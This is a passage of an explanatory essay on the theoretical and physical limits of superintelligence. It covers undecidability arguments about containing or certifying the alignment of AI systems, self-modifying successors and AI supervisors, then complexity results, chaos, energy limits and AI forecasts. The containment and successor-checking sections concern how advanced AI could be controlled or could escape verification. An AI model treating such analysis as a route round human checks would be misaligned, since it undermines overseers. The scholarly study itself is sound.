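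The definition of containment is also strict, because the control strategy has to be right about harmless programs as well as harmful ones. A cautious checker could approve only programs it can prove harmless. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would have to reject infinitely many harmless ones. In the 2021 journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues claim only that "total containment" is impossible.

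They also argue that checking a superintelligence should be harder than identifying busy beavers, which are much smaller programs. When they wrote this, about 40 five-state machines were still undecided, and mxdys's proof has since settled them all. But a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. Nobody knows whether the six-state machine Antihydra stops, while engineers have proved that a whole operating system works as specified.

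### Arbitrary programs and designed ones

The operating system example comes from *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The reply points out that engineers need to predict only the programs they intend to run, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

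CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. Designers could build a system that does not, and a system good at solving problems would mostly choose programs likely to finish. People can carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they choose which ones to carry out for reasons that others can often understand.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledged that engineers can prove programs correct, but only when the programs and their inputs are restricted, as in train scheduling. A superintelligence that worked on epidemics or climate change would need a language that can express any program, powerful sensors, and the state of the world as its input.

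A language that can express every program can also express simple ones, so the language is not a serious obstacle to a proof. The input is a bigger obstacle, because a proof would have to cover every situation the system might meet or rely on a description of the world that could be wrong. CSER accepts that real AI systems may be too complex to predict in practice. Its argument removes a mathematical objection to proving them safe, without proving that any particular system is safe.

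### Speed and Rice's theorem

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions whether Rice's theorem applies to traits such as intelligence. The theorem covers a trait only if programs that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. A trait that includes a time limit fails this test, because adding enough pointless steps to a program that meets the limit makes it too slow without changing its answers.

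Fox argues that many of the traits people care about include a time limit. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have been less likely to call it intelligent. A self-driving bus with one second to avoid a crash cannot act morally if it deliberates too long. Fox's definition of containment also depends on how a machine works, because a machine could expose secret information in its memory without outputting it. He agrees with Alfonseca and colleagues that containment would be undecidable if it depended only on output. Otherwise, he considers it an open question whether a program could decide which machines are intelligent, moral or contained.

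Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but adding a time limit does not necessarily make a trait decidable. For example, a program could receive a row of n 1s, run Antihydra for n rounds, and do harm if Antihydra has stopped by then. This program always finishes, and its running time grows only moderately with the length of the row. It is harmless on every input if and only if Antihydra never stops. Any program can replace Antihydra in this construction, so a method that could always tell whether a program was both fast and harmless would solve the halting problem, even though Rice's theorem does not apply.

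### What a step limit achieves

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can decide for every AI system whether it is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. They represent the designers' intentions by a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each output. They propose starting with a few parts that provably satisfy the judge and combining them only in ways that preserve this property. Every system built this way is aligned by the judge's standard.

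For example, suppose a neural network should output a probability but might output any number. Engineers can add a final step that replaces numbers below 0 with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. As long as the network finishes, the output is then between 0 and 1 for every input, and engineers can prove this without understanding the network.

An ordinary neural network finishes running because each layer carries out a fixed number of operations. A language model might never stop, because it keeps writing until it produces a marker that ends the text, so developers stop it after a fixed number of steps. Software that calls the model repeatedly, as an AI agent does, adds another loop and needs its own limit.

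A short program shows what such limits achieve:

1. Read a program p.
2. Run p.
3. If p stops, open a valve.

If opening the valve is harmful, predicting harm means predicting which inputs will open it, which is the halting problem. But suppose the program accepts only inputs of up to 20 bits and stops running p after 1,000 steps. There are then 2,097,151 possible inputs, and trying them all takes at most about 2.1 billion steps of p. An ordinary computer could do this in minutes and list every input that opens the valve.

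Guaranteeing that a program always stops is not enough. The program that follows Antihydra always stops, but nobody knows whether it is harmless. The number of steps or the length of the input also needs a fixed limit.

| Steps the program may take | Inputs | Can one method decide, for every such program, whether the valve ever opens? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Any length | No |
| A limit that grows with the input | Any length | No |
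| At most 1,000 | Any length | Yes, because the program can read at most 1,000 symbols |
| Any number, but it always stops | At most 20 bits | Yes, by trying every input |

Melo and colleagues write that guaranteeing that a system stops also makes its other properties decidable. This isn't true in general, but it is true of their main example, a network with inputs of a fixed length. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ cases to check. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ cases. Melo and colleagues suggest dividing the inputs into regions where the network follows a linear rule and checking each region instead of each input.

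Melo and colleagues also stress that a decidable question can have an unwelcome answer. The modified valve program is easy to check, but it fails the check if any of the short programs stops in time. Even when a system passes, the result is only as good as the program that judges it, and they regard writing a judging program that captures what people want as the main practical difficulty.

### Certifying general intelligence and alignment

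Majumdar's preprint *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a range of tasks, how often each task occurs, a scoring method, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can correctly decide which agents meet this definition.

This proof has a gap. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that never answer, whereas Majumdar considers only agents that stay within the budget. If the budget sets a fixed time limit, and a program can generate the tasks and calculate the scores, a checker could run an agent on enough tasks to estimate its average score to any desired accuracy. It would fail to reach a verdict only if the average exactly equalled the pass mark.

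Majumdar also concludes that an agent cannot certify its own general intelligence. Even if the theorem held, it would rule out only a procedure that gave the right verdict on every agent. An agent could still be right about itself. For example, a procedure that always printed "yes" would be correct for a generally intelligent agent, though it would give nobody a reason to believe the answer.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no system flexible enough to count as AGI can be certified, not even the finite systems that Melo and colleagues recommend. A program can check any one finite system, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita considers a guarantee covering all finite systems necessary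 because an AI system that modifies itself could turn into any of them.

That conclusion depends on the system being able to grow without limit. A system with a fixed amount of memory can have only finitely many versions, and a program could in principle check each one. Gumbau Mezquita makes the stronger practical argument that even one finite system can take impossibly long to check in the worst case.

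*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that results of this kind make it less likely that a general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended use, but do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### Checking a successor

A superintelligence that designed its own successor would face the same problem. If it is a program, Rice's theorem applies to it however intelligent it is, so it cannot have a method that correctly judges every possible successor.

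Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. For certain rules, no program can decide for every version whether the next one will have the same safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no program can predict whether the next version will be safe, even if the present one is known to be safe.

The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and each change removes all its answers except the one for input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and a checker that always outputs "unsafe" is always right about it. The undecidable question is whether the present version is safe.

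The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose each present version only prints the text of some program T, and its successor runs T and then does harm. Every present version is harmless, but its successor will do harm if and only if T stops.

Majumdar calls plans for repeated self-improvement "ill-posed" if they rely on the system certifying that its successor is generally intelligent. But a machine does not need to judge every possible successor. It needs to find one good design that it can prove safe, and it can discard any that it cannot prove safe. It could also limit itself to kinds of change that it has proved preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem need not apply to a system restricted in this way, though the restriction would rule out some improvements.

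Gumbau Mezquita also considers using one AGI to supervise another. A supervisor that could fully check an AGI would have to be an AGI, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, as with the proof of the fifth busy beaver number. A superintelligence might find a long proof that its successor was safe, and a small program that people understood could check it. Some safe designs would fail this check because nobody could find a proof for them.

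Gödel's second theorem creates a further difficulty if the successor makes its own decisions by proof. Suppose a machine and its successor both reason from a set of axioms F, and the successor takes an action only after proving from F that the action is harmless. The machine tries to prove in advance that every action the successor proves harmless will in fact be harmless.

If F already proves that an action is harmful, the machine would have to prove that F does not also prove the action harmless. This would amount to proving that F is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

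The machine could get around this difficulty in at least two ways. It could check each of the successor's proofs separately instead of relying on a general guarantee. Or it could adopt "F is consistent" as an extra axiom, which would let it trust a successor that used only F, provided that a finite run would reveal any harm. But if every generation trusted its successor this way, each would have to reason from weaker axioms than the one before.

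### Random bits and random tests

Giving the checker random bits would not help it decide which programs are harmful. The 1956 theorem on probabilistic machines implies that if a checker with random bits gave the right verdict on every program with probability above one half, an ordinary program could always give the right verdict.

A halting oracle would help more. To find out whether an ordinary program would do harm, a checker could write a simulation of it that stops only at the first harmful action, then ask the oracle whether the simulation ever stops. But if the superintelligence could use the same oracle, there would again be cases the checker couldn't predict.

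If the system being checked uses random bits, the checker has to assess the probability of harm. A program can confirm that this probability is above one in a million by following sequences of random bits until the harmful ones have a combined probability above that. In general, it cannot confirm that the probability is lower, because some of the remaining runs might still lead to harm. With a fixed step limit and a fixed input, there are only finitely many sequences, so the checker can calculate the probability exactly.

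There may be too many sequences to follow in practice, but random tests can provide evidence. If a system had a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm in each trial, it would pass three million independent trials only about 5% of the time. The results apply to real use only if the trials resemble the situations the system will face there. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, a system can pass every test on a finite list and still fail on the next input. Tests alone cannot rule this out, but a proof based on the program's text sometimes can.

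## What the limits mean for forecasts of superintelligence

The limits on computation are mainly useful for forecasting what a superintelligence could do, especially on tasks that depend on long-range prediction, slow experiments or large amounts of energy. They provide little evidence about when one might arrive.

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would bind a superintelligence. The first two columns below follow their list, and the third adds something a forecaster could measure.

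| Limit | Example | Possible input to a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | The halting problem | None that is obvious |
| Complexity | Problems that take too long in the worst case | Running times on typical cases |
| Physics | The energy needed to erase a bit | Computation per joule |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace | How long the experiments take |
| Physical manipulation | The time and energy it takes to build things | Rates of construction |
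| Ignorance | Measurements with finite precision | How fast prediction errors grow |

Genewein and colleagues add that these limits do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could have a particular ability, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate.

### How forecasters arrive at dates

Some forecasters extrapolate the growth of computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of "effective compute" by multiplying 1.5 for the computation a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10, which gives a 10-billion-fold increase over ten years. They do not convert this into a date, because nobody knows how ability depends on compute. Ability would rise by one step a year if each equal step took ten times as much compute, but tenfold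 a year if it were proportional to compute.

Others extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time at tasks of 320 minutes. This figure had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take about five more doublings, or 15 months at the faster rate and 2.7 years at the slower one. A later correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

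A third method is to ask people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

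None of these methods includes a term for undecidability, and leaving it out is reasonable. A limit delays superintelligence only if it stops machines before they surpass human experts. Forecasters compare machines with people or with earlier machines, and none of them can solve the halting problem. METR could not assign a length to the task of deciding, for every program, whether it halts, because no person can complete it.

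### Hard problems that people solve anyway

Computational complexity might seem a more serious obstacle. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. It is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. For 24,978 places in Sweden, the number of possible round trips has almost 99,000 digits.

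Researchers nevertheless found the shortest route. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units on 18 March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his route could be improved by less than 0.01%. In May 2004 they raised this lower bound to 855,597, which proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest possible. The full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

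Finding the route and proving it optimal required different methods. Helsgaun's program started with a complete route and repeatedly swapped a few links for others that shortened it. To get a lower bound on the length, the researchers solved an easier problem in which a route may use a fraction of a link, so its best solution cannot be longer than the best real route. They then raised the bound by adding constraints that every real route satisfies but the fractional solution violated. When this stopped helping, they chose a link and split the problem into routes that use it and routes that don't.

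The general problem is still hard despite this success, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and maps of real places have structure that an algorithm can exploit. Forecasters therefore cannot conclude that a superintelligence will do badly at a task just because the task is NP-hard. They also cannot assume that typical cases are easy, since cryptographers look for problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key.

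The proof does support one firm prediction, that no machine, however intelligent, will ever find a shorter route through those places if the table of distances stays the same.

### Is human-level AI too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that complexity theory rules out the main route to human-level AI. They claim that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in polynomial time. If so, large increases in computing power would bring only small improvements, and extrapolating past growth would be misleading.

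Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Give an engineer ideal conditions. She can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method she likes.
2. Her method has to produce, in polynomial time, a program of limited length whose behaviour is human-like noticeably more often than random guesses would be.
3. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of data source. A short program can reproduce the first kind perfectly, while no short program can predict the second kind much better than chance.
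4. The engineer's method could distinguish them. She would run it on the data and test the resulting program on new examples.
5. A learning method that always worked would therefore let a probabilistic machine solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most theorists believe this is impossible.

Later that year, Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The hard sources in step 3 are artificial and conceal the answers to hard problems, and nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles them. He sees two barriers to repairing the proof. It would need a precise definition of "human-like", and it would have to take into account that any real learning system finds some patterns more easily than others.

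Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. The proof uses no facts about people, so it cannot show that their behaviour is among the hard cases. There is also a precedent in a 1988 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that training a neural network with only three units is NP-complete if the network has to fit its data perfectly. Engineers have since trained networks with billions of weights, because they do not need a perfect fit to every possible set of data. If NP-hard problems are as hard as most theorists believe, van Rooij and colleagues' theorem still rules out a learning method that is guaranteed to work on every source, but a forecast of human-level AI does not depend on one.

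### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some complexity limits are only conjectures, and AI systems have apparently just refuted an important one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which a formula is a list of conditions on at most three variables each. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines ETH as the claim that, for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2ᶜⁿ steps, ignoring polynomial factors. If ETH held, each extra variable would, on average, multiply the worst-case running time by at least a fixed factor. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999, and hundreds of papers rely on it.

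On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI system had disproved it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

where O hides a constant factor. As n grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts ETH.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The rules share switch 2, so we cannot count the settings for each rule separately and multiply.

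The method adds a parameter T and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The count then becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits into two parts with 3 and 1 valid settings, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the line's slope of −2, we can work back to the true count of 5 at T = 0. For large formulas, the line becomes a complicated curve, and the main difficulty is finding enough values of T at which the problem nearly splits.

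The result is probably correct, but experts have not finished checking it. The Czech site Root.cz, in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, reports that a formal proof in the proof checker Lean confirms a slightly slower running time that would still refute ETH. Such a proof is unlikely to contain a faulty step, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, who has long doubted ETH. Brunner and colleagues already treat the hypothesis as false, but Eurasia Review still described the results as claims in early December.

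Even if the result is correct, most of the theory built on ETH still holds in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)) for formulas of length L, for every fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms do not contradict it. For the travelling salesman problem in the plane, for example, ETH implied that the worst case takes at least about 2^√n steps. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below one half, such as 0.49.

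The new algorithms would also lead to faster methods for some other problems, but not all. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of finding a small set of points in a network that touches every link. The known conversions to 3-SAT do not appear to help if the chosen points must also be connected to one another.

Nobody could use the algorithms in practice. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant in OpenAI's general bound were 3, the algorithm would beat trying every setting only for formulas with more than about 10¹²⁶ variables. They also work out the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of rules per variable, and find that it guarantees an improvement only when the number of variables and rules has more than a billion binary digits.

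Anthropic's version is not much closer to being useful. Majdoddin (2026) improved it with the help of Claude models in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. For formulas with one rule per variable, he estimates that the improved version would outperform the best known methods at about 2⁴²⁰ (roughly 10¹²⁶) rules. For general formulas, he argues that no algorithm of the same broad type could outperform them below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

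AI systems have also produced evidence for new limits. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of a conjecture about algebraic formulas on 23 November. The conjecture implies that there is no efficient general way to calculate the permanent of a matrix, a sum that looks almost the same as the determinant, which is easy to calculate. Anthropic's proof has passed three independent machine checks, but there is no public record of a full review by mathematicians. The result would not settle whether P equals NP.

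The next day OpenAI claimed to have found exactly how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two square matrices must grow with their width. With the usual method, doubling the width multiplies the number of operations by 8. OpenAI's figure is 2²·²⁵, or about 4.8, with a proof that no method can do better for very large matrices. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication, so this limit would restrict how much algorithmic efficiency can grow through faster multiplication, but not through other means, such as reaching the same performance with a smaller network.

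### Predicting a chaotic system

Limits on prediction are easier to quantify. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by a roughly constant factor in each unit of time. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the length of time for which a prediction remains useful as

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/Cε),

where ε is the initial error, δ is the largest acceptable error, λ is the rate of growth and C is a constant.

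Suppose errors in a simplified weather model double every day, and a forecast is useful until it is off by one degree. If C is 1, the formula gives these results.

| Initial error | Length of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| One thousandth of a degree | 10 days |
| One millionth of a degree | 20 days |
| One billionth of a degree | 30 days |

Each extra day of forecast requires measurements twice as precise. If instruments became ten times more precise every year, forecasts would lengthen by only 3.3 days a year. Greater intelligence could produce a better model or better instruments, but it could not recover details that nobody had measured.

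The real atmosphere may be less predictable than this. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. If so, each further improvement in precision extends the forecast by less time than the one before, and the forecast can't be extended past a limit, which he estimated at a little over two weeks.

Ganguly also argues that no agent can calculate, for every deterministic environment, how far ahead it can predict. His proof is only a sketch, and even if it is right, an agent could still estimate this limit for a particular environment. Meteorologists do so by running the same model from slightly different starting points and seeing when the results diverge. Ganguly suggests that errors in long chains of reasoning by language models might accumulate in a similar way, but he offers no data. The comparison is imperfect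 because a language model can check a step of its reasoning and correct it.

A superintelligence could also work around chaos. It could predict averages, as climate scientists do, or measure often and adjust its actions. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can keep some chaotic systems on a regular path. Small adjustments can be enough because these systems are so sensitive to small changes, which also makes them hard to predict.

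### Energy, speed and memory

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K this is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Simas (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Proof*, cites experiments that confirm the limit to within 10%. With one gigawatt of power, a data centre could therefore erase at most

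10⁹ / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

Nvidia's B200 chip, announced in 2024, carries out about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second on roughly 1,000 watts. A gigawatt could run a million of these chips if cooling and other equipment needed no power. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits, the chips would erase 4.5 × 10²⁴ bits a second. Landauer's limit allows nearly 80,000 times as many for the same power.

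Engineers may encounter other obstacles first. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the energy efficiency of the standard type of microprocessor could improve only about 200-fold. If it grew by 50% a year, it would reach that ceiling in about 13 years. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which clears its memory by running its steps backwards, could in principle use less energy. Simas points out that it would still have to keep a record of its work if anyone wanted to check the answer.

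Two other physical limits are far looser. According to Hans Bremermann's limit, a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. That is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. The Bekenstein bound says that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π. As an earlier example showed, this allows 2.6 × 10⁴² bits in a one-kilogram object with a radius of 10 centimetres. A neural network with a trillion 16-bit weights needs only 1.6 × 10¹³.

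Yet even these allowances would not make every brute-force search possible. Without a quantum speed-up, a computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Bremermann's limit and testing one setting per bit processed, would take about 80 million years to test all 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings of 300 true-or-false variables. Ordinary software can solve many formulas of this size in seconds because it rules out huge groups of settings at once. The physical limit therefore rules out testing every setting one by one, but does not necessarily prevent a computer from solving the formula.

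For the next decade, electricity is likely to be a tighter constraint than any of these limits. If spending on hardware grew 2.5 times a year for ten years, it would increase about 9,500-fold. If energy efficiency improved only as fast as computation per dollar, electricity use would grow by the same factor, so one gigawatt would become 9.5 terawatts, nearly three times the world's current average electricity generation. Genewein and colleagues accept that spending may slow. They estimate that better chips and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year, so a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost less than a thousand dollars in ten years.

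Physics does exclude one kind of forecast if we take it literally. Suppose AI systems speed up AI research so much that the growth rate is proportional to the level x already reached. Then

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t),

where x₀ is the starting level and k is a constant. If growth starts at 10% a year, x becomes infinite after ten years. No physical quantity of computation can do this, so the curve must eventually level off. But the known limits are so far above present computers that they do not reveal when it will.

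### Would a superintelligence be less powerful than forecasters suppose?

The limits give more reason to doubt what a superintelligence could do than to doubt that one will arrive. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a system far beyond human ability might not be able to cure ageing, build arbitrary structures with nanobots or upload human brains. Landgrebe and Smith's emphasis on complex, changing systems is also more convincing as a reason to doubt such abilities than as a proof that human-level AI is impossible.

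The time experiments take could be the most important limit. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend seven of those years running trials to see how patients respond. Even AIXI would have to wait for the trial results. If a machine did all the other work instantly, the project would still take seven years, which is only about 1.4 times faster. Forecasters who assumed that research would speed up a thousandfold because the machine thinks a thousand times faster would be badly wrong about this project.

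Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. In June 2003 nobody knew whether Helsgaun's route was the shortest, but researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, so a superintelligence could not have improved on it by more than that. Where researchers can prove such a bound, they can predict the most that extra intelligence could gain without knowing anything about the machine.

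These points do not show that superintelligence would be weak, because its competitors face the same obstacles. A company whose weather forecasts stayed accurate a day longer than everyone else's could profit without being able to predict next month. A machine that could not shorten a trial might still choose better drugs to test and run many trials at once. If one candidate in ten succeeds, testing ten in parallel gives a 65% chance of at least one success in the same seven years it takes to test one.
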